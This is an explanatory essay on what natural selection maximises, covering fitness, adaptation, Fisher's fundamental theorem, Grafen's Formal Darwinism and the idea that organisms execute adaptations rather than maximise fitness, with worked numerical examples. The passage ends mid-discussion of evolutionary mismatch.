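# What natural selection maximises and what organisms do

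## Natural selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection is the process that makes a heritable trait more common when the trait helps organisms survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 to explain why living things suit their surroundings so well, and biologists still explain it that way. The explanation concerns populations over many generations, but people easily confuse it with what an individual animal or person is doing at a given moment, or what it wants (if it wants anything).

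For most of human prehistory, calories were scarce. People who liked sweet food ate more of it, left more descendants on average, and passed on the taste. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on Read the Sequences, describes one ancestor after another who liked sugar, ate an apple and reproduced, until everyone had the taste. This history explains why the taste exists. When a person eats ice cream today, receptors on the tongue respond to the sugar, circuits in the brain make the experience rewarding, and the person wants another spoonful. Offspring play no part in this process, so the ice cream tastes just as good to someone who has decided never to have children.

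Many genes come in more than one version, called alleles. Heritable variation means differences between individuals that their offspring tend to inherit, such as a tendency to tan easily, but not a suntan itself. Natural selection is the change in the frequencies of heritable variants that results from their different effects on survival and reproduction. New variants come from mutations, which are errors in copying DNA. The zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, stressed that mutations occur regardless of what the organism needs. Any fit between organisms and their surroundings therefore has to come from the selection that follows.

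### Fitness

Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" has long been criticised as circular. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring, the phrase means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring, which explains nothing. Biologists have sometimes invited this objection by defining fitness in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 defined the fittest individuals as those most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation.

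Most philosophers of biology answer that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Similarly, a hare whose sharp hearing and strong legs give it a good chance of leaving many young is fit even if lightning kills it before it breeds. On this view, fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type of organism or allele in a given environment, not the number of offspring an individual happens to have. "Expected" here means the average weighted by probability, so a type with an even chance of leaving no offspring or four has an expectation of two. This removes the tautology, because the fitter type will probably leave more offspring but may not.

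A simple average is not always the right expectation, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. One type has two offspring every year. Another has one in odd years and three in even years, which also averages two. Over two years the steady type multiplies by four and the variable type only by three, and over ten years the factors are 1,024 and 243. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for the steady type, but that is the figure for nine years.) Reproduction compounds, so a bad year reduces long-run growth more than an equally good year increases it. Brandon concluded that a general definition has to subtract some function of the variance in offspring numbers, and that nobody can specify that function before examining the case. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey later proposed a long-run growth rate over all of an organism's possible lines of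 descent. The simple average works well enough when the environment is steady and the population is large.

Relatives carry many of the same alleles, so an allele can also spread through its effects on them. Inclusive fitness therefore adds an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, to its effects on its own. Relatedness between full siblings is one half. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring and thereby enables its full sister to rear three more than she otherwise would have. The sum is −1 + 3 × ½, or +½, so alleles that dispose animals to help in such circumstances can spread. The sum includes only the extra offspring that the individual's own behaviour brings about, not nieces and nephews that would have existed anyway.

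### Adaptations and adaptive traits

An adaptation is a trait that exists because its effects raised the fitness of ancestors who had it. A trait is adaptive if it raises fitness now, regardless of its history. A trait can therefore be an adaptation without being adaptive, or the reverse.

The taste for sugar is an adaptation that may no longer be adaptive. Where sweets are cheap, it leads people to overeat, and Read the Sequences suggests that eating chocolate leads to weight gain, then fewer dates, then fewer children. The last steps are conjecture, and testing them would require counting whether people with a sweet tooth have fewer children. The taste would still be an adaptation whatever the result.

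Conversely, a trait can be adaptive without being an adaptation. An example is a man's unusual willingness to donate to sperm banks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists such donation among the things that would increase people's reproduction but that most people decline to do. His willingness is adaptive, perhaps highly so, but it is not an adaptation to sperm banks, which are far too recent to have shaped anyone's inclinations. The same is true of a beneficial mutation when it first appears, since it raises its first bearer's fitness but has no history of selection behind it.

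Claims about a trait's history are harder to check than claims about its present effects, because nobody can measure the fitness of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, propose an indirect test of whether a trait is an adaptation. The trait should have many features improbably well suited to solving a problem that ancestors faced, these features should be unlikely to have arisen by chance, and the trait should not be better explained as a by-product of something else. The redness of blood fails the last criterion because it is a by-product of the chemistry of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen. The test provides evidence but not proof, and it requires knowing what the ancestral problem was.

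### One generation of selection

The simplest mathematical description of selection is the replicator equation. Let x be the present frequency of a type, w its fitness, and w̄ the mean fitness of the whole population, with each type counted in proportion to its frequency. The type's frequency in the next generation is

x′ = x · w / w̄

Suppose a new type makes up 1% of a population and has a 10% advantage, with a fitness of 1.1 compared with 1 for everyone else. Mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, so the type's new frequency is 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001, or about 1.099%. This is slightly less than 1.1% because the type itself raises mean fitness above 1.

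The type's share of the population changes very little in one generation, but if its advantage holds, it passes half the population in the 49th generation and 99% in the 97th. It gains about 2.4 percentage points in a generation when it starts at 50%, but less than a tenth of a point when it starts at 99%, because almost all its competitors are then of the same type.

The equation depends only on the ratio between fitnesses. Fitnesses of 2.2 and 2 give the same result as 1.1 and 1, or as 0.88 and 0.8, although in the last case the population shrinks towards extinction while the fitter type spreads through it. Present frequencies and fitnesses completely determine the next step, so nothing about the future enters the equation. It has the same form as Bayes's rule for revising probabilities on evidence. The simplest version assumes that offspring belong to their parent's type, that the advantage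 stays constant, and that the population is large enough for luck to average out. In a small population, luck alone can make a type more or less common, which biologists call drift.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, which he considered equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it migrate in response to certain stimuli, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks such a constitution and stays put. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate. Finally, a mass of cold air came through from the north on 25 August.

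Day length, the bird's physiology and the drop in temperature are the proximate causes of the flight. They explain how the mechanism works in the individual. The winter shortage of food and the inherited disposition are the ultimate causes, which explain why selection favoured such a mechanism. The food shortages responsible for this selection occurred over many earlier winters, when birds that stayed behind tended to die. The coming winter cannot make a warbler leave in August, and the warbler does not need to know about winter in order to leave.

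This division goes back at least to the zoologist John Baker in 1938, but Mayr's article made it standard. Mayr thought it would resolve many disputes, and he illustrated this with a passage from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is far too young to live on land. On Mayr's view, Loeb had found what triggers the growth of the legs, and this does not refute the earlier explanation.

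### Tinbergen's four questions

Two years later Niko Tinbergen, an ethologist (a biologist who studies behaviour), divided the problems more finely, into four. He took causation, survival value and evolution from Julian Huxley and added ontogeny, meaning development within the individual's lifetime. All four can be illustrated with a behaviour he studied in the black-headed gull. Shortly after a chick hatches, the parent carries the empty eggshell away from the nest.

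Causation concerns what triggers the behaviour. Researchers placed dummy shells at the nests and found that colour was the decisive cue, not shape. According to Stanford University's *Empty Shells*, the gulls removed dummies that resembled real shells, were less inclined to remove red or blue ones, and left green ones that blended with the grass. A red shell on grass is no harder to spot than a white one, at least to a human eye, so the gulls cannot simply have been removing whatever might give the nest away.

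The *survival value* of the behaviour is what it does for the gull's survival and reproduction. In *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull*, Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962) found that carrion crows and herring gulls discover white eggs more readily than the black-headed gull's normal, camouflaged ones. A broken shell shows its white lining, so removing it helps to keep the nest hidden. This is good evidence for the function, but it is not conclusive. Tinbergen wrote that "the ultimate test of survival value is survival itself", in the natural environment.

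There is little evidence on *ontogeny*, or how the behaviour develops in the individual. Molly and Jennifer (2006), in *Eggshell Removal in Shorebirds*, a page for a biology course, treat the removal as instinctive and the colour preference as learned. They cite an experiment in which gulls that had been incubating blue or red dummy eggs still preferred to remove white shells. This does not show whether the preference is learned, because the birds might have learned the colour in an earlier season or never have had to learn it.

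To study a behaviour's evolution, meaning how it arose and changed over the history of a lineage, biologists compare related species. *Eggshell Removal By Laughing Gulls* reports that most gulls and terns remove their eggshells. Exceptions include kittiwakes, Sandwich terns and royal terns. The habit is plausibly old in the family, and the exceptions lost it. Kittiwakes, for instance, may have lost it because they nest on cliff ledges that few predators can reach.

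Causation and ontogeny are roughly Mayr's proximate causes, and survival value and evolution are his ultimate ones. These categories overlap more than textbooks suggest. Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, points out that survival value helps drive evolution, and that ontogeny has its own mechanisms, fitness effects and evolutionary history. Tinbergen acknowledged this, calling his classification "pragmatic rather than logical". It is useful here because it separates survival value, which one can test on living gulls, from evolutionary history, and this is the distinction between calling a trait adaptive and calling it an adaptation.

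### An optimiser without aims

Even careful writers sometimes describe selection as an agent. Mayr wrote that natural selection "does its best" to favour genetic programmes that increase fitness, but on the same page he called the word "purpose" singularly inapplicable to evolutionary change. "Does its best" is shorthand rather than his considered view, though the shorthand still has some value.

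In a minimal sense, a process is an optimiser if it repeatedly moves a system towards states that score higher on some quantity. It need not represent the quantity or compare alternatives in advance. Selection in the worked example meets this standard. Mean fitness climbs from 1.001 towards 1.1 although nothing in the population measures it or responds to it, and a mutation that improved on the new type could start another climb. Whether selection maximises anything once fitnesses shift with circumstances is disputed. This sense of optimising is weak because it doesn't require foresight. A person designing a screwdriver imagines the screw beforehand and can accept a worse prototype today to get a better tool next month. Selection can do neither, so a variant that lowers fitness now gets no advantage from benefits it might bring fifty generations later.

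Mayr was willing, however, to call the behaviour of individual organisms purposive. He argued that a bird migrating or avoiding a predator acts towards an end because it carries a programme, partly inherited and partly open to learning, that directs its behaviour. He reserved "teleonomic" for systems that run on such a programme. Selection shaped the programme, but the end it directs the bird towards is reaching the south or escaping the predator.

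Natural selection changes the frequencies of heritable variants according to their effects on survival and reproduction, and it has no aims. If an organism has aims, they come from the working of the mechanisms that selection produced, and they need not include reproduction.

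## In what sense natural selection maximises fitness

When a type with a steady 10% advantage spreads through a population, mean fitness rises until almost every individual belongs to that type. Many biologists generalise from cases like this. The behavioural ecology textbook by Davies, Krebs and West, for example, starts from the idea that selection designs individuals to maximise their fitness. Population geneticists, who study how allele frequencies change, mostly doubt this generalisation because they know of many models in which selection alone makes mean fitness fall.

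The two groups are partly talking about different things. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguished four claims people make when they say selection maximises fitness.

### Four claims about maximisation

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape. In the version that textbooks now use, each position on the ground stands for a set of allele frequencies, and the height of the ground is the population's mean fitness. Selection takes the population uphill to the nearest peak, which may be lower than others across the valley. This picture combines a claim about where populations stop with a claim about which way they move. Birch treats these as two claims and adds a matching pair about individual organisms:

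- **MAX-A (mean fitness, equilibrium).** A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum.
- **MAX-B (mean fitness, change).** Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness, even if something else keeps it from reaching a maximum.
- **MAX-C (individual fitness, equilibrium).** A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that gives it the highest fitness among the feasible options.
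- **MAX-D (individual fitness, change).** Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards a point where every organism has that phenotype.

A population is at equilibrium when its allele frequencies no longer change, and the equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour. Behavioural ecologists rely on something like MAX-C when they predict an animal's behaviour by asking which option would be best for it.

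In the companion article *Fitness maximization*, Birch argues that none of the four claims entails any other. Facts about where populations stop don't settle which way they move. Every peak could be a stable stopping place even if selection were bad at bringing populations to the peaks, and selection could always move a population uphill without the population reaching a peak. MAX-C and MAX-D are independent of each other for the same reason. Two small models show that the claims about mean fitness are also independent of the claims about individuals, which is less obvious.

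### A population where the fittest genotype stays rare

People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. The allele that causes sickle-cell anaemia in people with two copies protects people with one copy against malaria. Suppose, for illustration, that in a malarial region fitness is 0.9 for people with no copies of the allele, 1 for people with one copy (heterozygotes), and 0.2 for people with two.

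Let p be the frequency of the ordinary allele. If people mate at random, an ordinary allele is paired with another ordinary allele with probability p and with a sickle allele with probability 1 − p. The average fitness of its carriers is therefore 0.9p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.1p. For the sickle allele the average is p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.8p. The two are equal when p = 8/9, or about 0.889. The ordinary allele spreads when p is below that value and the sickle allele spreads when p is above it, so the equilibrium is stable.

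At this equilibrium 79% of newborns have no sickle allele, just under 20% have one, and 1.2% have two. Mean fitness is 0.911, the highest that any allele frequency gives under random mating, so the population is at a peak, as MAX-A requires. Yet four newborns in five have a genotype less fit than the heterozygote, and further selection between these two alleles will not change that, because heterozygotes do not breed true. When both parents are heterozygotes, on average a quarter of their children have two sickle alleles and another quarter have none.

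Suppose instead that the population started with heterozygotes only. Everyone would have the best phenotype, and mean fitness would be 1. After one round of random mating, only half the newborns would be heterozygotes, and mean fitness would be 0.775. Selection would then raise the mean to 0.911, as in MAX-B. But the share of heterozygotes, which have the fittest phenotype, would fall from 50% to about 20%, contrary to MAX-D.

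### A population where selection lowers mean fitness

In the second model, animals meet in random pairs, and each either helps its partner or doesn't. If neither helps, each has two offspring. An animal that helps has one fewer offspring, and its partner has three more. Offspring inherit their parent's behaviour.

Two helpers who meet have 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 offspring each. Two non-helpers have 2 each. If a helper meets a non-helper, the helper has 1 and the non-helper has 5. A non-helper therefore has one more offspring than a helper with the same type of partner. If x is the frequency of helpers, the average fitness is 1 + 3x for helpers, 2 + 3x for non-helpers, and 2 + 2x for the whole population.

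Non-helpers spread from any starting frequency. If they start at 1% of the population, they are a majority after 19 generations and eventually replace all the helpers. Selection alone thus reduces mean fitness from nearly 4 to 2, the lowest value it can take in this model.

Helping could spread between full sisters with the same loss to the helper and gain to the partner. But partners who meet at random are no more closely related than any other two members of the population, so the partner's gain doesn't count towards the helper's inclusive fitness, which falls by one offspring.

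The individuals do end up maximising in one respect. Once everyone has stopped helping, no animal could have more offspring by behaving differently, since a lone helper would have 1 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which each individual's behaviour is the best response to what the others are doing. MAX-C and MAX-D hold here if "highest fitness" means highest given the behaviour of the rest of the population.

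| Claim | Sickle-cell model | Helping game |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A: stable equilibria are peaks of mean fitness | holds | fails |
| MAX-B: selection raises mean fitness | holds | fails |
| MAX-C: at stable equilibria every individual has its best option | fails | holds, given what others do |
| MAX-D: selection leads towards that state | fails | holds, given what others do |

So neither claim about mean fitness entails either claim about individuals, and the reverse entailments fail too.

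The claims about mean fitness can fail even without social behaviour. They hold for a single gene when mating is random, each genotype has a fixed fitness and genotypes differ only in survival. In 1964 Patrick Moran described a two-gene model in which mean fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak in mean fitness. This can happen because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. An allele may spread because it works well with its carriers' other genes, and then lower the fitness of offspring that inherit it with different genes. When fitness depends on how common a type is, as in the helping game, a stable equilibrium can even be a minimum of mean fitness.

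### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1941 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher constructed an example in which mean fitness falls, although the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" he had announced in 1930 seems to rule this out. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in a population's fitness at any time equals its genetic variance in fitness at that time, and variance, which measures how widely values spread around their mean, is never negative. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

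George Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, explained how both could be right. Fisher meant only the part of the change in mean fitness that he ascribed to natural selection, but readers had assumed he meant the total change. Price blamed forty years of confusion on Fisher's presentation, and listed its many misprints, missing explanations and contradictions.

Fisher's "genetic variance" is what geneticists now call additive genetic variance. To calculate it, one assigns each allele a number β, its average effect, and predicts an individual's fitness by adding the numbers for its two alleles. The average effects are the values that minimise the squared errors of these predictions across the population. The additive variance, V, is the variance of the predictions. V is zero in the sickle-cell population at equilibrium because the two alleles do equally well on average,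 even though individual fitnesses range from 0.2 to 1.

If P is an allele's frequency, mean fitness w̄ equals 2ΣPβ, where the sum runs over the alleles. Both the frequencies and the average effects can change by the next generation, to P′ and β′. The total change in mean fitness is

Δw̄ = 2Σ(P′β′ − Pβ)

Fisher's theorem concerns the change that would have occurred if the average effects had kept their old values. For a population with separate generations,

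partial change = 2Σ(P′ − P)β = V / w̄

In the helping game, mean fitness falls even though the change the theorem describes is a gain. Suppose half the animals help. Helpers have a fitness of 2.5 and non-helpers 3.5, so the mean is 3 and the variance is 0.25. In the next generation the share of helpers falls to 0.5 × 2.5/3, or 41.7%. If each type had kept its old fitness, the mean would have risen to 3.083. This gain of 0.083 is the variance divided by the mean (0.25/3), as the theorem predicts. But there are now fewer helpers to meet, so every animal has 0.25 fewer offspring on average, and the actual mean is 2.833, a fall of 0.167.

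The theorem is therefore true and very general. It holds for any number of genes and any pattern of mating, provided that the population is large and each parent passes on its alleles fairly. It is this general because it leaves out the effects of environmental change, and Fisher counted everything that alters the average effects as a change of environment. This includes the weather, crowding and other species, but also interactions between the two alleles of a gene (dominance) and between different genes (epistasis). As Price put it, selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions that existed an instant earlier. Since the conditions keep changing, Price thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under selection as to rise.

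Fisher did not care about the total because he measured fitness as a rate of population growth, which must stay close to zero over long periods, or the species would die out or cover the earth. He was interested in the balance between selection and a deteriorating environment. Price accepted that this was Fisher's reason but was still disappointed, because he wanted a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard, and Fisher's theorem does not use one.

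Whether the partial change should be called the part "due to selection" is still disputed. Birch argues that it shouldn't, because selection changes allele frequencies, which often changes the average effects. One could reply that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the other genes. But when genes interact, selection always changes that environment, so the reply only restates the cases in which MAX-B was already known to hold.

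In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Alan Grafen (2018) defends Fisher's label. He divides the change in a population's mean for any trait into three parts, which come from changes in allele frequencies (with each allele's average effect held constant), changes in how alleles combine into genotypes, and changes in the trait value of each genotype.

Grafen argues that the combining of alleles should not count as selection. He considers a self-fertilising population with no differences in fitness, where heterozygotes halve in frequency every generation. If heterozygotes are shorter than the midpoint between the two homozygotes, average height rises although nothing has been selected. The allele-frequency part of the change is zero, as it should be. He argues that changes in the value attached to each genotype should not count either, because they come after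 selection has acted and so cannot influence it.

The argument from self-fertilisation is convincing, but the one from foresight is weaker, since a process needs no foresight to cause an effect. In the helping game, animals lose 0.25 offspring because selection has removed some of the helpers. Grafen's measure is sensible for the immediate effect of selection on the alleles present, but it doesn't show that the full effect is an increase, and he explicitly leaves fitness maximisation for another occasion.

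### Alleles that spread by harming their carriers

Fisher's theorem assumes that a parent with two different alleles passes each to half its offspring. Some alleles are passed to more than half, a phenomenon called segregation distortion or meiotic drive. The best-known case is the t-haplotype of the house mouse, a block of genes usually inherited as a unit. A male with one copy passes it to about nine in ten of his offspring, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Embryos with two copies usually die, and any males that survive are sterile.

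A driving allele can spread even if a single copy also does harm. Suppose that mice with one copy of the t-haplotype leave 20% fewer offspring than other mice. Females pass it to half their offspring and males to 90%, an average of 70% instead of the usual 50%. While the t-haplotype is rare, its frequency relative to the ordinary allele rises 12% each generation (0.8 × 0.7/0.5 = 1.12), even though every mouse that carries it reproduces less. It stops spreading when mice with two copies become common enough.

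In another example, genes in the mitochondria of some flowering plants stop the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria are structures in the cell that release energy and carry a little DNA. They generally pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so their genes lose nothing if the plant makes no pollen, and gain if it puts more resources into seeds. The plant's other genes pass through both seeds and pollen. The philosopher Robert Wilson, reviewing Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, reports Okasha's view that this male sterility makes sense as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

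"Goal" is a metaphor here, but the difference it describes is real. Selection favours alleles that leave more copies. Usually an allele can do this only by helping its carriers reproduce, so what increases the allele's fitness also increases theirs. When an allele can spread in another way, it can leave more copies without its carriers reproducing more, and "selection maximises fitness" is ambiguous unless one specifies whose fitness.

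### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Since 1999 Grafen has been trying to put the idea of organisms as maximisers on a mathematical footing, in a project he calls Formal Darwinism. It concerns individual fitness, so it is closest to MAX-C and MAX-D. On one side it uses an equation that Price published in 1970. If p is the frequency of an allele within an individual, w is the individual's number of offspring, and transmission is fair, then the change in the population's average p is

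Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) / w̄

The covariance is positive if individuals with more copies of the allele tend to have more offspring. Grafen also uses the economist's idea of an optimisation programme, which consists of a set of feasible options and a quantity to maximise. Here the options are phenotypes and the quantity is expected fitness relative to the population mean.

Two definitions connect the sides. There is *scope for selection* if some possible allele would be expected to change in frequency. There is *potential for positive selection* if some feasible phenotype is doing better than average or would do so if it were present. Grafen proved four links:

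1. If every individual has the best feasible phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all fall short of the best by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and each allele's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best feasible phenotype.

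The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that transmission is fair, and that all individuals face the same problem, so that any two who swapped phenotypes would also swap fitnesses. The original 2002 version also excluded social behaviour. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour by replacing an individual's own reproduction with its inclusive fitness, but he still assumed that fitness does not depend on how common each type is. Sahotra Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism* (2014), finds it implausible that selection maximises anything closely related to fitness when fitness depends on frequency.

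The fourth link resembles the claim that populations at equilibrium consist of optimal individuals, but differs from it because, as Birch argues, the absence of scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. In the sickle-cell model, allele frequencies are stable at p = 0.889, but individuals differ in fitness, so there is still scope for selection by Grafen's definition, which covers any possible allele, including one that nobody carries. Conversely, a population made up only of heterozygotes has neither scope nor potential, because everyone already has the best phenotype. But one generation later only half the population is heterozygous, and mean fitness has dropped from 1 to 0.775.

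According to Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, behavioural ecologists would need such a proof to show that the available variation is not too constrained and that genetics will not keep the best phenotype from taking over. The four links establish neither, and would hold even if genetic obstacles were everywhere and organisms were badly adapted. Similarly, the links for populations that are still changing hold even when three types replace one another in an endless cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the population makes no lasting progress.

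Grafen had himself acknowledged the heterozygote problem and conceded that such cases might cast doubt on the meaning and value of the links, though he regards them as exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte reply that interactions between genes are common. They also argue that if biologists' success with optimality models shows that the problem cases are rare, then that success justifies the models and the links add nothing to the justification. In his response to the commentaries, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admitted some overselling, rejected all claims of substantive technical error, and left open whether an optimisation programme is the right way to represent design in organisms.

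Grafen and his critics may disagree less than the exchange suggests, because the critics do not dispute that the links follow from his assumptions. Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links as axioms for fitness, since any quantity that satisfies the third link can differ from fitness only by an added constant. Birch later offered a more sympathetic reading, in which Grafen has defined an unusual kind of equilibrium where every individual is optimal. MAX-C is then true of that kind of equilibrium, but nobody has proved that populations tend to reach it.

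### When selection produces well-fitted traits

Mutation can sometimes remove the obstacle. In 1996 Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop if a new allele appeared that protected against malaria and never caused anaemia, whichever allele it was paired with. Its carriers would have a fitness of 1 in a population whose mean was 0.911, so it would initially become almost 10% more common each generation. Eventually it would replace both older alleles, and everyone would have the best phenotype.

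This also removes a conflict between MAX-A and MAX-C, since MAX-A can describe where a population settles in the short run and MAX-C where it ends up after many such mutations. But the argument depends on the right mutation appearing, and on malaria persisting long enough for it to spread. In a newly colonised habitat, the population may never get beyond a temporary stop. Hammerstein's final stop is also a Nash equilibrium, so in the helping game it is a population where nobody helps.

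Natural selection maximises fitness only as a local, statistical tendency. Among the variants present at a given time, those that leave more copies under current conditions tend to become more common. Over many generations this can produce traits close to the best feasible ones, provided that suitable variants arise, a parent's alleles have equal chances of being passed on, gene interactions don't block the best phenotype (or new mutations overcome the block), and conditions stay similar for long enough. If fitness depends on what other organisms do, a trait can be best only given their behaviour.

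Many traits do come close to the optimum, and Birch suggests reasoning backwards from them. If selection produces near-optimal traits only under special conditions, then finding a near-optimal trait is evidence that the trait evolved under those conditions, and biologists can look for independent signs of them. On this view, an optimality model supplies a hypothesis about a trait's history, which remains unconfirmed until someone has examined the trait's genetics.

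## Organisms as executers of adaptations

A warbler might leave for the south on nearly the best possible date because it works out which date would give it the most descendants. Such a bird would be a fitness maximiser, an organism that chooses, in each situation, whatever would most raise its fitness. It might instead have inherited a mechanism that responds to shortening days and cold air, which have usually coincided with the right time to leave in its part of the world. That would make it an adaptation-executer, an organism whose inherited mechanisms respond to cues without aiming at fitness. The two birds would behave the same way as long as the cues stayed reliable, so a well-timed departure alone does not show which kind of bird it is.

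### How the thesis developed

The thesis that organisms are executers of adaptations grew out of a criticism of method by the evolutionary biologist George Williams. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), he argued that measuring reproductive success concentrates attention on the rather trivial matter of how well an organism happens to reproduce. "The central biological problem is not survival as such, but design for survival", he wrote. He wanted biologists to recognise an adaptation by how precisely, economically and efficiently it solves a problem. He also objected to the idea that selection could prepare a species for future conditions.

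The anthropologist Donald Symons applied this to the human mind. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he wrote that fitness maximising exists "neither in the design nor in the designer". A mind whose only rule was to rear as many offspring as possible would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win". In a 1992 chapter, he added that there can be no general problem solver because there is no general problem.

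Tooby and Cosmides worked out the causal argument in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). In their account, an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", and its surroundings supply the inputs. They also explained why people find it natural to suppose that animals strive for whatever selection favours. Selection and an animal's pursuit of a goal are both feedback processes, so people are tempted to treat them as one.

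The wording now quoted, "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", comes from a 1992 chapter by the same two authors. They illustrated it with a woman salting her eggs. They thought it better to ask what mechanisms give people a taste for salt, and how those mechanisms would have met the body's needs in the Pleistocene, than to ask how the salt increases her fitness. They allowed that some mechanisms are directed at goals, but at more immediate ones than fitness, such as staying warm or protecting an infant.

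Eliezer Yudkowsky adopted their sentence in a 2007 essay, available on Read the Sequences, that traces the taste for sugar through its ancestral history. He distinguished four things that people often merge under the word "purpose": a taste bud's ancestral history, its physical structure, its present effects, and what eating chocolate means to the person eating it. He also rejected the compromise view that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes among hunter-gatherers, since nobody asks what that would be before acting, and hunter-gatherers had no chocolate.

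Yudkowsky overstated one point when he claimed that a person deliberately maximising inclusive fitness would never eat a cookie unless starving. A single cookie barely reduces fitness, and sharing one might even help such a person find a partner. It is more plausible that they would avoid a lifelong habit of eating too many.

### The argument and its premises

The case for the thesis has three premises:

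1. Selection retained heritable variants because of their average effects in the past.
2. Selection cannot adjust one individual's behaviour to that individual's present situation.
3. An organism cannot perceive the fitness consequences of an act at the moment it acts.

The conclusion is that organisms inherit mechanisms keyed to proxies, meaning perceptible cues or goals that correlated with fitness in the past.

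The first premise follows from how selection works, but "the past" needs defining. Tooby and Cosmides call the conditions that shaped a trait its "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". The term refers to a statistical summary of the conditions that ancestors met, weighted by how often they met each one and how much it mattered for fitness, rather than to a place such as the African savannah. Each adaptation has its own, so the conditions that shaped the eye differ from those that shaped language.

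Tooby and Cosmides also claim that the last 50,000 human generations matter a hundred times more than the last 500. This is too simple because it counts every generation equally. A single gene with a steady 10% advantage can take over a population in about a hundred generations, so 500 are enough. The ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk is an example, which they accept as an exception. The longer history matters for complex adaptations, which need many genes to spread one after another.

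The second premise is nearly true by definition, since only populations, not single animals, undergo selection. Some behavioural ecologists have nevertheless written as if animals did, at each moment, whatever their fitness required. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals acquire useful changes through their own efforts, except that here the change would be instant.

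An organism that executes adaptations can still be very flexible, provided that an inherited mechanism produces the flexibility. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiata* typically starts life as a female and becomes male when it is the largest fish in its group. The change suits the fish's present circumstances very well, but it follows from a rule linking sex to relative size that selection favoured in earlier generations. Tooby and Cosmides count the rule as the adaptation, not the maleness or femaleness it produces.

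The argument depends most on the third premise. An animal can taste that a meal is sweet, but it cannot detect how many grandchildren the meal will bring. Planning does not remove this difficulty, because a planner also needs a way to recognise which outcomes to aim for.

Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that an all-purpose fitness maximiser is impossible in principle. A decision rule has to use cues, and a cue is informative only if the environment links it to an outcome. Across all possible environments, any cue could accompany any outcome, so a rule that had to work in all of them could not rely on any cue and would choose at random.

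That argument is valid, but it excludes only a device that would succeed in every conceivable environment, which no animal needs. It leaves open the possibility of a device that succeeds in the environments that actually occur, or one that represents fitness as its goal and pursues it badly. The chess analogy has the same gap. A program that contained only the rule "win" could not play, but programs that play well do contain a definition of winning, along with much else.

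Whether any animal contains an internal definition of fitness is an empirical question, but there are good reasons to expect that none does. Feedback about fitness is slow and is complete only after the animal dies. A variant that ate when its blood sugar fell would therefore have replaced one that relied on feedback about how many grandchildren it had.

### When the proxy and fitness come apart

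One can distinguish an executer from a maximiser only when a cue no longer predicts fitness, because the executer then keeps responding to the cue while the maximiser changes its behaviour. Ideally, an experimenter would vary the cue without changing the fitness consequences, then vary the fitness consequences without changing the cue.

A maximiser with poor information also makes mistakes, just as a person who wants money may accept a forged banknote. An error is therefore better evidence that an animal is executing adaptations, rather than maximising fitness, if the animal has information that something is wrong or prefers the fake to the real thing.

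An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a mechanism operates in conditions unlike those that shaped it and no longer has its former effect. If this leads animals to prefer an option that lowers their fitness, they are in an evolutionary trap.

In a classic 1938 study, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back, with small sideways movements that keep it from slipping away. If the experimenter takes the egg away halfway, the sideways movements stop, but the goose goes on drawing her bill back to the nest. The egg's position guides the sideways movements, but the pull towards the nest continues to its end once triggered.

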